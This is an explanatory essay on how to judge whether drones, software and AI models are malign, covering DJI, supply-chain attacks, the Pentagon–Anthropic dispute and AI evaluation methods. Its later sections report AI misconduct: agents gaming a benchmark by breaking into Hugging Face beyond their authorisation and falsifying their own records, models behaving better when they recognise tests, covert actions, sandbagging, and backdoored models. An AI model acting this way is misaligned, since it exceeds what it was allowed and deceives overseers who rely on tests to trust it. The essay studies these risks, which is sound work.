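Judging a drone by whether it has permission to be there has two advantages. Permission is recorded, so two commanders with the same records should reach the same answer, and an investigator can check it afterwards. A commander can also act before an attack is imminent. Someone who maps a base's hangars on Monday may be preparing to bomb them on Friday, and if the commander waits until the second drone is clearly attacking, it may be too late to stop it.

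But the answer is only as reliable as the records. At Fort Hancock, the military knew of no authorised flight, but the drone belonged to the government. The rule also still requires judgement about purpose, because "surveillance" partly describes a purpose. A drone that passes a base on its way to photograph a house for sale will film the base too. A hostile pilot can also pass the test by obtaining permission or copying the identity of somebody who has it.

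The word "threat" also loses some of its meaning. If a base recorded 50 threats last year under the old approach and 200 this year under the new one, the danger might not have changed. An official who cited the increase as evidence of more attacks would be treating missing paperwork as an attack. Officials similarly stretched the word "narco-terrorist" in the boat strikes.

The stakes are usually much lower with a drone because nobody is aboard. A permission rule is easy to defend as a reason to track a drone, find its pilot or jam it, but it is a weaker reason to fire a laser near an airport, where a mistake can endanger bystanders. The commander would also make fewer mistakes if CBP, the FAA and the military shared one current list of their flights, which would have cost very little compared with the laser at Fort Hancock.

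## What inspecting a device can show

An examiner with an unknown drone on a workbench can open it and usually has weeks to work out what it does, whereas a guard watching it over a fence has only minutes.

She can take the drone apart and look up each chip. A microphone or a second radio that the manual doesn't mention would need explaining. She can copy the *firmware*, the program stored in the device, and work out how the drone would behave in conditions she didn't test. This is slow, because manufacturers usually supply only machine code and often encrypt it. She can also connect the controller to a network she runs, fly the drone, and record where every message goes and how large it is. A big upload to an unknown server after each flight is suspicious even if encryption hides its content. Serial numbers, invoices and customs papers can show who made the drone and who handled it on the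 way, if nobody forged them.

The drone's traffic is evidence of what it did, but the examiner can also look in its code for evidence of what it could do. A hundred test flights would almost certainly catch a drone that secretly sent data on one flight in 20, chosen at random. A thousand flights over a car park would not catch one that did so only near naval bases, but the examiner might still find that condition in the code.

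### Three claims about DJI

DJI, based in Shenzhen, is the world's largest drone maker, and its camera quadcopters are popular with American hobbyists, farmers and police. People who call them a spying risk may mean any of these:

1. The drones send data they shouldn't.
2. Somebody could make them send it.
3. The Chinese government could compel DJI to make them send it.

An examiner can record a drone's traffic to test whether it sends data, and read its code to judge whether somebody could make it send data. Examining a DJI drone cannot show whether Beijing could compel the company to make it send data, because that depends on Chinese law and politics.

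In August 2017, a US immigration and customs office in Los Angeles wrote that it had "moderate confidence" that DJI was passing data on American infrastructure and law enforcement to the Chinese government. DJI called the allegations false. That same month, the US Army told its units to stop using DJI products, but it cited cyber vulnerabilities, a weaker claim than the immigration office's.

Three later studies found no sign of secret transmissions. Kivu Consulting, which DJI hired in 2018, bought ordinary drones and concluded that owners could control whether the app sent their photographs, video and flight logs to DJI. Idaho National Laboratory tested drones for the Department of Homeland Security in 2019 and reported no major concern about leaks. In 2020, Booz Allen Hamilton, working for the American drone company PrecisionHawk, found no evidence that data was going to DJI, China or any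 other unexpected recipient. But the last two studies focused entirely or mostly on a Government Edition that DJI had designed to keep data from leaving the drone, so they are weaker evidence about the models sold in shops.

There is better evidence that somebody could make the drones misbehave. In July 2020, the security firms Synacktiv and GRIMM reported that DJI's main Android app could update itself from DJI's servers instead of Google's app store, so DJI could have put new code on a customer's phone without Google checking it. DJI answered that the feature stopped people from using hacked versions of the app that removed safety limits, and that nobody had shown any misuse. In 2023, researchers at Germany's Ruhr University Bochum and CISPA described 16 flaws in DJI drones that an attacker could exploit without help from DJI or Beijing. Some let the attacker crash a drone in flight. The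 researchers also showed that the drones broadcast the pilot's position unencrypted. DJI fixed the flaws they reported.

Nearly all of these studies had a sponsor with a stake in the result. DJI paid for Kivu's, and a defence technology vendor commissioned Synacktiv's. That is a reason to check the work, but the results don't conflict. A drone can send nothing improper now and still have an app that would let its maker change that later.

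In January 2024, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published guidance citing China's 2017 National Intelligence Law, which obliges organisations to support state intelligence work. DJI replies that it can't hand over data it never receives, and in June 2024 it stopped American users from syncing flight logs to its servers. This is a good answer to the fear that Beijing will demand DJI's stored data, but it doesn't address the fear that Beijing will order the company to send out a harmful update.

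### What the blacklists decided

The Pentagon put DJI on its list of Chinese military companies in October 2022. A company can be on that list without making drones that spy. In DJI's case, the courts have been considering whether the company contributes to China's defence industry.

A federal judge upheld DJI's listing in 2025. *Chinese drone maker DJI gets fresh chance to escape Pentagon’s blacklist* (Godoy and Freifeld, 2026) reports that an appeals court told the judge on August 14, 2026 to reconsider, because he had relied only on the unclassified record. The appeals court found "no publicly stated rationale" for the Pentagon's belief that DJI contributes to the defence industry. According to *Pentagon Faces Court Again Over Classified Evidence* (OK! Magazine, 2026), however, the court rejected DJI's due process claim and accepted that China had named the company a "National Enterprise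 Technology Center", which qualifies it for tax breaks and subsidies. DJI stays on the list while the judge examines the classified evidence (*DJI scores a win in fight against US ban*, Tom's Hardware). The Pentagon can't contract with listed companies, and from 2027 it can't buy their products through third parties either.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which must approve radio equipment before anyone sells it in the United States, has done DJI more commercial damage. Tom's Hardware's *DJI sues the FCC over its prohibition on importing new foreign-made drones* explains that in 2024 Congress gave DJI a year to get a formal security review from a government agency. No agency did one, so DJI was automatically added to the FCC's "Covered List." In December 2025, the FCC listed all foreign-made drones, including those from American allies. DJI can still sell models the FCC has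 already approved, but it can't get new ones approved.

In February 2026, DJI asked the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, to overturn the decision. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Chinese Drone Company Sues FCC Over Blacklisting* (2026), DJI argues that the FCC banned a whole category of products without making findings about individual ones or offering a chance to contest them. The FCC replied that the law left it no discretion. The Ninth Circuit doesn't appear to have ruled yet.

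In late 2026, DJI is on both lists, and no court has decided whether its drones spy. The ban doesn't remove the drones already flying in the United States, which are the only ones that could be spying there now. It therefore makes more sense as a way to reduce dependence on a Chinese supplier over the coming years than as a response to fears of spying. DJI says it would welcome an independent audit. An audit could largely settle whether current models send data they shouldn't, and would help determine whether somebody could make them do so, but it couldn't show what the Chinese government might demand in a crisis.

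### The unit on the bench

An audit would also cover only the units that somebody opened. If a supplier tampers with one drone in 1,000 and an examiner opens ten, her chance of finding a bad one is about 1%. She would have to open roughly 3,000 for a 95% chance. These figures assume that the supplier picks units at random. A spy interested in one ministry would tamper only with that ministry's order, so inspecting drones bought in shops would not reveal the tampering.

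This happened to Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group and political party. On September 17, 2024, thousands of pagers it had handed out exploded across Lebanon and in Syria. Walkie-talkies exploded the next day. Lebanese officials said the explosions killed at least 37 people, including two children, and injured around 3,000. Two months later, Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu acknowledged that he had approved the operation.

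Hezbollah's pagers had worked normally for months, so nobody could have told from their behaviour that they were weapons. They carried the brand of a Taiwanese company, which said it had licensed its name to a firm in Budapest. Hungarian officials said that firm had no factory in the country. Reuters reported that Hezbollah had screened the pagers on arrival and found nothing suspicious, and that fake web shops and posts had given the product a believable history. An expert who examined one of the company's genuine pagers would have correctly judged it harmless, but that would not have shown whether Hezbollah's were safe.

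These pagers were malign only if the harm they caused was wrongful, and lawyers disagree about whether it was. Israel's defenders call the attack unusually selective, because Hezbollah gave the pagers to its own people. The UN's human rights chief objected that the attackers couldn't have known who was holding each pager or standing nearby. A treaty protocol that Israel has joined also bans booby traps built to look like harmless portable objects.

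The attack is a poor reason for most people to fear their own phones. Billions of ordinary devices are in use, and very few of their owners are worth years of an intelligence service's effort. An armed group buying devices in bulk during a war is much more likely to receive ones that have been tampered with.

### Updates and compilers

A clean inspection also goes out of date when the software changes. An owner who installs an update has to trust code that the inspection didn't cover. If she refuses updates, the drone keeps its old flaws, including the 16 that the German researchers found.

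Updates from a trusted company can be dangerous too. In 2020, intruders whom the US government linked to Russian intelligence hid code in an update from SolarWinds, a Texas software company. SolarWinds signed the update and up to 18,000 customers installed it. The intruders had inserted the code while the company's computers were building the program, so its programmers would not have found it by checking their source code.

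In a 1984 lecture, "Reflections on Trusting Trust", Ken Thompson, who helped create the Unix operating system, explained why reading a program's source code isn't enough to rule out a back door. A *compiler* is a program that turns source code, the text programmers write, into machine code that a computer can run. Thompson imagined a compiler that secretly adds a back door whenever it compiles the program that checks passwords. A programmer who read the compiler's source code would notice this trick, so Thompson added a second one. When the compiler compiles a new copy of itself, it puts both tricks into the copy. The attacker can then delete them from the source code, and each new compiler will still contain them and add the back door.

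Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." Nobody can follow that rule completely, since even a programmer who wrote every line would need to run it on a chip made by someone else. An examiner also has to trust equipment she didn't make, and if she relies on a chip to report its own contents, a compromised chip could give a false report.

The computer scientist David A. Wheeler later worked out a partial defence. The examiner compiles the suspect compiler's source with a second, unrelated compiler, uses the result to compile the same source again, and compares the final program with the suspect one. If the suspect is clean and the settings are chosen carefully, the two should match exactly. She still has to trust the second compiler, but an attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in the same way to fool her.

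Even a perfect inspection would show only what the drone was like on the day of the test. Whether DJI sends out a harmful update in 2028 depends on decisions nobody has made yet, so anyone worried about that has to judge the company.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon made a judgement of this kind about an American AI company in 2026. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon insisted that Claude be available to it for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address, and that Claude couldn't yet conduct lethal autonomous warfare reliably. On February 27, Hegseth announced that he was having the company labelled a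 "supply-chain risk". The formal designation followed within days, under two laws.

Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, gave the government's reasons in a memo. He wrote that the Pentagon would have to operate "a black box controlled by a hostile party", which might contain hidden biases or back doors. He also warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation.

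Anthropic sued in two courts. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dealt with the technical claims first in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (August 27, 2026). Nobody disputed that Anthropic can't see, change or shut off a model once it is running on military systems. The company can only supply a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before using. By then the government had shifted to arguing that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" replacement. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model.

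That left trust as the only reason specific to Anthropic. Lin found that the government had no real basis for expecting sabotage and had illegally punished the company for criticising it in public. Before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to provide Claude. The day after he signed the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Officials who feared sabotage would be unlikely to have done either. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* quotes Lin's view that the risk assessment was based on a "core misunderstanding" of the technology, which Anthropic could have cleared up if anyone had asked.

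On September 25, an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The law that Lin applied covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the law in the Washington case covers "any person" who may "otherwise manipulate" a product, and that the majority thought training a model to refuse certain tasks could count as manipulation. Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" and "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions. They held that the label depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Bloomberg Government's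 *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that she called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the court still hadn't decided, though Morse thought it would probably take the case (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but the ruling doesn't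 bar other agencies from using it.

The Pentagon's best argument holds even if nobody intends sabotage. Thayer (2026), who also filed a brief supporting the government, stresses in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* the uncertainty that arises when a vital supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". If a commander has planned an operation around a program, an unexpected refusal could be as harmful as sabotage. The Pentagon's tests might not reveal such a refusal either, because a trained model can behave in ways that its tests never trigger.

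But that is true of any company's model, so it isn't by itself a reason to single out Anthropic. The company's open refusal is good evidence that it would refuse again but weak evidence of secret sabotage, because a saboteur would have had more reason to sign the contract and keep quiet. The Pentagon therefore had a reasonable case for buying from another company, which Lin agreed it was free to do. Its case for treating Anthropic as a hidden enemy was much weaker, and neither court found that Claude itself was malign.

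### Trusting the maker

Judging a device by who made it is easier than inspecting it. A clerk can apply a rule against Chinese drones by reading a label, while inspecting every model and update would take a large laboratory. The rule is also sometimes right, because a foreign government's power over a manufacturer is a real danger that no test of the device can reveal. An air base that buys a different drone may also lose little more than money.

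Other buyers lose more, as the US Interior Department did in January 2020 when it grounded about 800 drones, nearly all of them Chinese-made or with Chinese parts. It made exceptions for emergencies such as wildfires. Many of the drones had been used for work such as mapping land and counting wildlife, and Beijing could learn little from a wildlife count. The rule makes no distinction between a drone over a remote forest and one over a missile silo, although the same leak would do far more damage at the silo.

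Judging a device by its origin can also make a harmful one seem safe. For decades, governments around the world bought cipher machines from Crypto AG, a company in neutral Switzerland. In 2020 *The Washington Post* and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought the company in 1970 and rigged many of its machines so they could read customers' messages. A buyer who judged the machines by their country of origin would have thought them among the safest available.

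A buyer who can't decide whether to trust the maker can still limit what the device can do. A surveyor can fly a DJI drone with a controller that never connects to the internet and copy the pictures from a memory card, so the drone can't send them to DJI or the Chinese government during the survey. She still has to keep the drone offline afterwards, in case it has stored something to send later, and these steps don't prevent a fault from crashing it in flight.

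## Testing whether an AI system is benign

If a drone secretly sends data, somebody wrote the instruction to send it, and a careful examiner may find that instruction in the code. An AI model like Claude or GPT-5 contains no such instruction. It is a *neural network*, a huge set of numbers called weights that turn an input into an output through long chains of simple arithmetic. Engineers write a training procedure that adjusts the weights until the outputs resemble good examples or earn high scores. Nobody writes down how the finished model will respond when a user asks it to hide a fraud, and an examiner could copy every weight and still not know how it would respond.

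The developer of an AI system may not know whether it is benign. Whoever put the explosives in Hezbollah's pagers knew what they were for, but a company can train a model with good intentions, describe it honestly and still be wrong about it. *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Yampolskiy, 2015) sorts dangerous systems by whether they became dangerous before or after release, and by whether the cause was someone's intent, a mistake, the environment or changes the system made to itself. Yampolskiy considers deliberate design the worst case. For a tester, timing matters at least as much, because a test before release can't cover what a hacker or a customer does to the model later.

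People therefore have to infer a model's character from its behaviour in tests, its internal workings and its record in use. To study the internal workings, researchers can record the network's activity and use a *probe*, a small classifier trained to detect patterns that accompany lying, for example. But they need examples in which they already know the model is lying, and such labels are about as hard to get as labels for militants. The record in use is the most realistic evidence, but it becomes available only after people have started relying on the model, and it omits any harm that nobody noticed.

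### What a clean test record is worth

Suppose a developer runs a model through *n* independent tests and it never misbehaves. The rule of three, which limited how many of New Jersey's drone sightings could have been hostile, also limits the model's failure rate *p*. It comes from setting the chance of a clean record to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so

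*p* ≈ 3/*n*

This gives the following limits at 95% confidence:

| Clean trials | Failure rate could still be | Failures in 100,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1 |

The limit is an upper bound on the failure rate, and the true rate may be zero. But a developer whose model does ten million tasks a day would need about 30 million trials without a failure to show that it fails less than once a day. Whether occasional failures matter depends on how much harm each one does, since a hundred deleted databases could ruin several companies but a hundred rude replies would only be a nuisance.

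Real test suites usually support weaker claims than those in the table, because their trials aren't independent. If 3,000 trials are rewordings of 30 situations, and the model behaves the same way in every version of a situation, the developer effectively has 30 trials and a limit of about 10%.

The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble actual use. Test flights over a car park would miss a drone that leaks data only near naval bases. The assumption is even harder to satisfy with a language model, which, unlike the drone, can sometimes recognise a test.

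### Models that recognise a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition, shown in its reasoning or internal states, that it is being tested. Test scenarios are often easy to spot. For example, a model may be placed in a fictional company where, within a few minutes, it comes across an exposed password and an email revealing a scandal. It could behave well because it recognizes the test, much as a driver slows down near a police car, without any long-term plan to deceive anyone. Yampolskiy raises the more worrying possibility that an AI pretends to be benign for years and passes every relevant test.

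In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, published a study of *covert actions*, such as a model secretly withholding information that matters to its task. They trained OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o4-mini to avoid such actions. Across more than 180 test environments, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and the researchers found evidence that this awareness reduced covert actions. They couldn't rule out that it explained part of the improvement.

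A clean test record can be much weaker evidence if the model recognises when it is being tested. Suppose it recognises 90% of the tests and always behaves well when it does. Then only 300 of 3,000 clean trials provide evidence of how it behaves when it thinks the situation is real. The upper limit on its failure rate in those situations rises from 0.1% to 1%, or 1,000 failures in 100,000 uses. If it recognises every test, the developer has learned nothing about how it behaves when it thinks it is unobserved.

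It is hard to measure how often a model suspects it is being tested. Anthropic reported, also in September 2025, that Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced suspicion of a test in about 13% of the conversations in its automated audit. When researchers suppressed the internal signals that went with the suspicion, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. Counting what a model writes gives only a lower bound. In its 2026 system card for Mythos 5, the published report on the model's tests, Anthropic describes rates of evaluation awareness as "significant, and not always verbalized". Two measurements can also disagree. The blogger thezvi notes in *Claude Opus 4.8* that Anthropic found more voiced awareness in that model than in its recent predecessors, while data from Petri, an automated testing tool, suggested less. Anthropic apparently thought the Petri result was wrong.

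Testers can reduce the problem by building tests out of records of real use. It would also shrink if a model could never tell tests from real use and so treated every situation as a possible test. I wouldn't count on either for long, since a model that gets better at understanding its situation will presumably get better at telling them apart.

### Why no checker works on every program

If sampling a system's behaviour is unreliable, a program that could read other programs and prove them good or bad would be very useful. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Englert, Siebert and Ziegler, 2014) argues that no such program can always work. It describes a future in which cars drive themselves in convoys and terrorists have altered some of the software to cause crashes. Army drones land on suspicious vehicles and read their software. A drone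 must use deadly force if the software is malicious, and only then. The drone has all the information, nothing happens by chance, and exactly one choice is right.

Their proof starts from the *halting problem*, the question of whether a program will eventually stop or run for ever:

1. Suppose a checker could always answer this correctly for any program and any input.
2. Write a second program, Contrary, that reads a program's text and asks the checker whether that program would stop if given its own text. If the answer is yes, Contrary runs for ever. If the answer is no, it stops.
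3. Give Contrary its own text. If the checker predicts that it will stop, it runs for ever, and if the checker predicts that it will run for ever, it stops.
4. The checker is wrong either way, so it can't exist.

A programmer can attach to any program a harmful instruction that runs only if the program stops. A checker that could always tell whether the harmful instruction will ever run could also solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so no such checker can exist. Englert and colleagues show that this is true even if the programmer guarantees that the software finishes quickly on every input, because the checker has to consider inputs of every length.

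The theorem is correct. It shows that every checker fails on some program, but that program may differ from one checker to the next, so the theorem doesn't show that any particular system is impossible to check. A drone could correctly clear a thousand real autopilots and still fail on one written to defeat it. Englert and colleagues accept that the bad cases might be rare and artificial, and leave open how often a checker would fail in practice.

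A checker can also avoid mistakes by sometimes answering "don't know". That is unacceptable in the convoy example, where the drone has to choose, but a buyer can refuse any program that nobody has proved safe. Englert and colleagues recommend a similar approach, in which producers of intelligent machines supply a specification, the software, and a proof that a computer can check. That works for a railway signal, whose specification might say that two trains never get the same track, but nobody has written an equally exact specification of "does not cause serious wrongful harm".

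For a neural network that gives one reply of limited length, the theorem isn't even the main obstacle. Such a network always stops, and it has a finite number of possible inputs, so a tester could in principle try them all. With a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments and inputs of 1,000 fragments, there are 100,000^1,000, or 10^5,000, of them. The universe won't last long enough. (If the model can also store files and run programs it has written, the halting problem comes back.)

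Englert and colleagues worry that a government might excuse a war crime by calling the machine's error provably unavoidable. The excuse would fail because the theorem shows only that some error is unavoidable for any checker that always has to answer, not that this particular error was. The theorem also doesn't show that soldiers would do better, and Englert and colleagues deliberately make no claim about whether people face the same limit.

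### Behaviour that somebody planted

A different theorem concerns a dishonest trainer. In the 2022 paper *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir imagine a customer who pays an outside company to train a classifier. The company delivers one that works normally but contains a back door, which lets anyone with a secret key change its output.

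"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves two results about a customer whose classifier may contain a hidden backdoor. If she can only give the classifier inputs and see its answers, it would take her impossibly long to find even one input on which it differs from a version without the backdoor. This holds for any classifier, assuming that secure digital signatures exist, which most cryptographers believe. For certain simple kinds of network, it would take her impossibly long to tell the two versions apart even with all the weights and the training data, assuming that a particular mathematical problem is as hard as experts think.

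The stronger result doesn't cover today's large language models, though nobody has shown that they are immune. Both results also require an attacker who controls the training and knows cryptography. Nobody deliberately hides a fault that a model picks up by accident, so these results are more a reason to care who trained a model, as with compilers and chips, than a reason to stop looking for accidental faults. A customer may also be able to remove a back door's effect without detecting it. A 2024 paper by Goldwasser and other colleagues showed how to do this for some restricted types of problem.

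Experiments on language models have given mixed results. In January 2024, Anthropic researchers reported that they had trained models to misbehave only when a certain cue appeared, and that standard safety training failed to remove this behavior. Three months later, the company found that a simple probe could predict almost perfectly when these models were about to misbehave. The researchers cautioned that deliberately trained misbehavior might be unusually easy to detect, so this isn't strong evidence that probes would detect misbehavior that arose naturally.

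### Blind audits

Like every other method here, audits are hard to check because nobody knows what is wrong with an ordinary model. Anthropic avoided this problem in March 2025 by creating a model with a known fault and asking people who didn't know what it was to find it.

A reward model is a program that scores a language model's answers during training, and it makes mistakes. Researchers taught a language model about a list of such mistakes, partly invented, and trained it to exploit some of them. One was giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate, even where it doesn't belong. The language model learned to do whatever it had been taught would score highly, including exploiting mistakes it had not been trained to exploit, and not to admit this when asked. Four teams then had three days to investigate the model. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the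 hidden objective, using probes of the model's internal features, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send the model messages and did not find the objective.

One team is a small sample, but the difference is in the direction one would expect. Later studies suggest that three out of four was a good result:

- In July 2025, Anthropic gave the same puzzle to an AI agent that investigated by itself. It found the objective in 13% of attempts, or 42% when another agent pooled the findings of many attempts.
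- In December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute published a game in which one team trained some of five models to underperform deliberately in tests. The other team couldn't reliably tell those models from the honest ones.
- AuditBench, a 2026 collection of 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, showed that some tools that worked well by themselves didn't help an AI investigator that tried to use them.

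The institute's game was probably the most realistic in one respect, because some of its models were innocent. A team that knows it has a guilty model can keep looking until it finds something. Suppose one model in 20 has a hidden objective, and an audit catches 75% of those but also wrongly flags 10% of the rest. Only about 28% of the flagged models would have a hidden objective. Auditors of real models don't know how common hidden objectives are, how often their audits catch them, or how often they flag innocent models.

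### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though nobody had told them to. OpenAI had given them tasks from ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which an agent has to use a particular flaw in a practice program to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. The best public account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two investigators from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, worked on it with one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation.

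About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but roughly 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages. ExploitGym's designers estimate that, by accident, 30–40% of its practice programs can't be broken into through the intended flaw. Agents stuck on impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. They soon worked out how to calculate the flags, but they believed from the ExploitGym paper that a grader would check how they had got them. They thought they might learn how the grader worked from private files on Hugging Face. About 700 joined the attack, which reached private database records and code.

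OpenAI hadn't switched on any such check. According to METR, the agents could have earned full marks just by submitting the flags they had calculated.

The investigators had an AI system read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and tag their motives. An agent could have several:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the grader or reach it | 97 |
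| To find solutions or other agents' records | 89 |
| To gain shared access or passwords | 66 |
| To explore in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Because another agent assigned the work | 25 |
| To reset a practice program | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

Nothing in the table suggests a wish to hurt Hugging Face. Some agents even gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments that might help the others.

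The agents knew they were going too far. One noted that the user had authorised only the practice server. Another wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back. One refused to take part because it thought the activity was malicious, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access because that would be social engineering. But METR found that such concerns rarely changed what the agents did. In about 1,300 transcripts, only three to six agents considered telling a human, and none tried to. Some said that reporting wasn't their task or that they had nobody to tell.

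### Whether "malign" is the right word

"Malicious" seems wrong for these agents, because it implies that they wanted to do harm. They were more like students who break into a teacher's office to see the marking scheme. The students may have nothing against the teacher, but they know the office isn't theirs, and they still damage the door.

By the working definition, a thing is malign if it is disposed, by design or learning, to cause serious wrongful harm. The harm was wrongful because Hugging Face hadn't agreed to it. Its seriousness is more debatable, but breaking into a company and taking private records would be a serious crime if people did it. I think "malign" fits the system that did this, as long as the system includes thousands of agents running at once, impossible tasks, a way to communicate, and OpenAI's decision to turn off filters that normally block hacking. It's less clear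 that the word fits one copy of GPT-5.6 Sol answering questions about a tax return. Yampolskiy warned in 2015 that a group of AIs could become dangerous even if each was safe on its own, and testing one agent alone would not have shown what 1,200 did together.

The instructions told the agents to use only the intended flaw, and they spent days getting around that, so it is hard to defend them as only trying to do the task. Pursuing a score may be an even more worrying motive than hatred, because nearly every task has some kind of score, while few give a model a reason to hate anyone.

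The evidence about motive has gaps. The agents' written reasoning may not show what drove them. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also taken part in the attack, assigned the tags in the table, and the investigators didn't have time to check them carefully. They found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, so its summaries may be too charitable. METR also found that some agents had falsified small parts of their own records, and it couldn't rule out subtler cases.

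The terms METR agreed with OpenAI did not cover whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. Somebody would have to answer these questions to know what the model is disposed to do. The investigators also couldn't run the research model, because OpenAI had blocked access to it, even for its own researchers.

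### Looking for malice in consciousness

If both behaviour and written reasoning can mislead, it would help to detect a system's purpose directly. In *Agency in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Das (2023) proposes a way to do this for AI systems that become conscious. He relies on *integrated information theory*, which holds that an experience is identical to a certain structure of causes and effects inside a physical system. In the theory, the structure's size, written Φ, measures how conscious the system is, and its shape determines what the experience is like. Feigning kindness feels different from being kind, so Das argues that the two must have different shapes, and that a conscious system could therefore fake its behaviour but not its experience. Researchers would build a library of shapes and use it to identify whether a given AI was altruistic or malicious.

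The argument depends on many premises, and nobody has tested the important ones. For it to work, AI systems must become conscious in a way that resembles human problem-solving. Integrated information theory must be true, though many consciousness researchers doubt it. Altruism must also have a recognisable shape that is the same in different machines. Das himself says that the calculations are infeasible for all but very simple systems and the library doesn't exist.

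Two further problems would remain even with unlimited computing power. To label the shapes, researchers would need some AI systems that they already knew to be altruistic or malicious, which is what the method was meant to determine. The theory also applies to hardware, not software. Its leading proponents say that an ordinary digital computer has hardly any consciousness whatever program it runs, so on their view the method might find nothing in the chips that run today's models.

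Das is right that kind behaviour is weak evidence of a kind purpose if the system has a reason to pretend. But a system's disposition includes more than its purpose. The team that killed Zemari Ahmadi believed they were protecting people, and a scan of their feelings would presumably have shown that they were sincere.

### What a "very low" risk rating means

Most people who use a model will never see an audit of it, only the developer's own verdict. In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 said the company had judged an earlier and more capable model, Fable 5, to pose "very low alignment risk", and that Opus 5 showed no new concerning alignment properties. *Alignment risk* is roughly the risk that a model does harm by acting against what its developers and users intend. thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, quotes a qualification that the risk is higher than for models released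 before Mythos Preview, which came out earlier that year. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 likewise rates the risk as very low but higher than for previous Sonnet models.

"Very low" has no number attached, the same weakness as the Pentagon's "near certainty". It is also easy to misread. According to the card for Mythos 5, the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to further a user's goals, and its internal states show awareness that the actions are transgressive. That is compatible with a very low risk of catastrophe, but a customer would be wrong to take the phrase to mean that the model never knowingly does damage.

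According to its contents list, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 supports such a rating with three main claims: that experience with earlier models and the incentives in training give little reason to expect dangerous goals, that the alignment assessment found none, and that the model couldn't have undermined the assessment. The second claim depends on the third, because the assessment's findings would be worthless if the model could fool its testers. The third claim rests partly on the model's limited reliability at complex tasks, and this reason weakens as models improve.

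The LessWrong post *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8’s system card* argues that in places the card's reassurance "outruns the evidence it can actually give". It points to evaluation awareness (a model recognising that it is being tested), to behavioural tests that may not measure what they are meant to, and to the use of AI judges very similar to the model they were judging. METR had much the same worry about its own AI assistant. The post doesn't claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe, and the rating could be correct even if the argument for it is flawed. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing the details that its critics use.

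Outsiders can check some of this by buying access to a released model, repeating published tests, looking for behaviour that the card missed and comparing the card with incidents in use. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases of agents from leading AI companies defying what their users wanted, escaping from a test environment or making up results. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from that count without knowing how many tasks the agents did.

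Outsiders mostly can't examine the weights, the training data, the internal measurements, or models that a company uses but doesn't sell. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's August risk report covers one such unreleased model and describes the situation only up to July 15.

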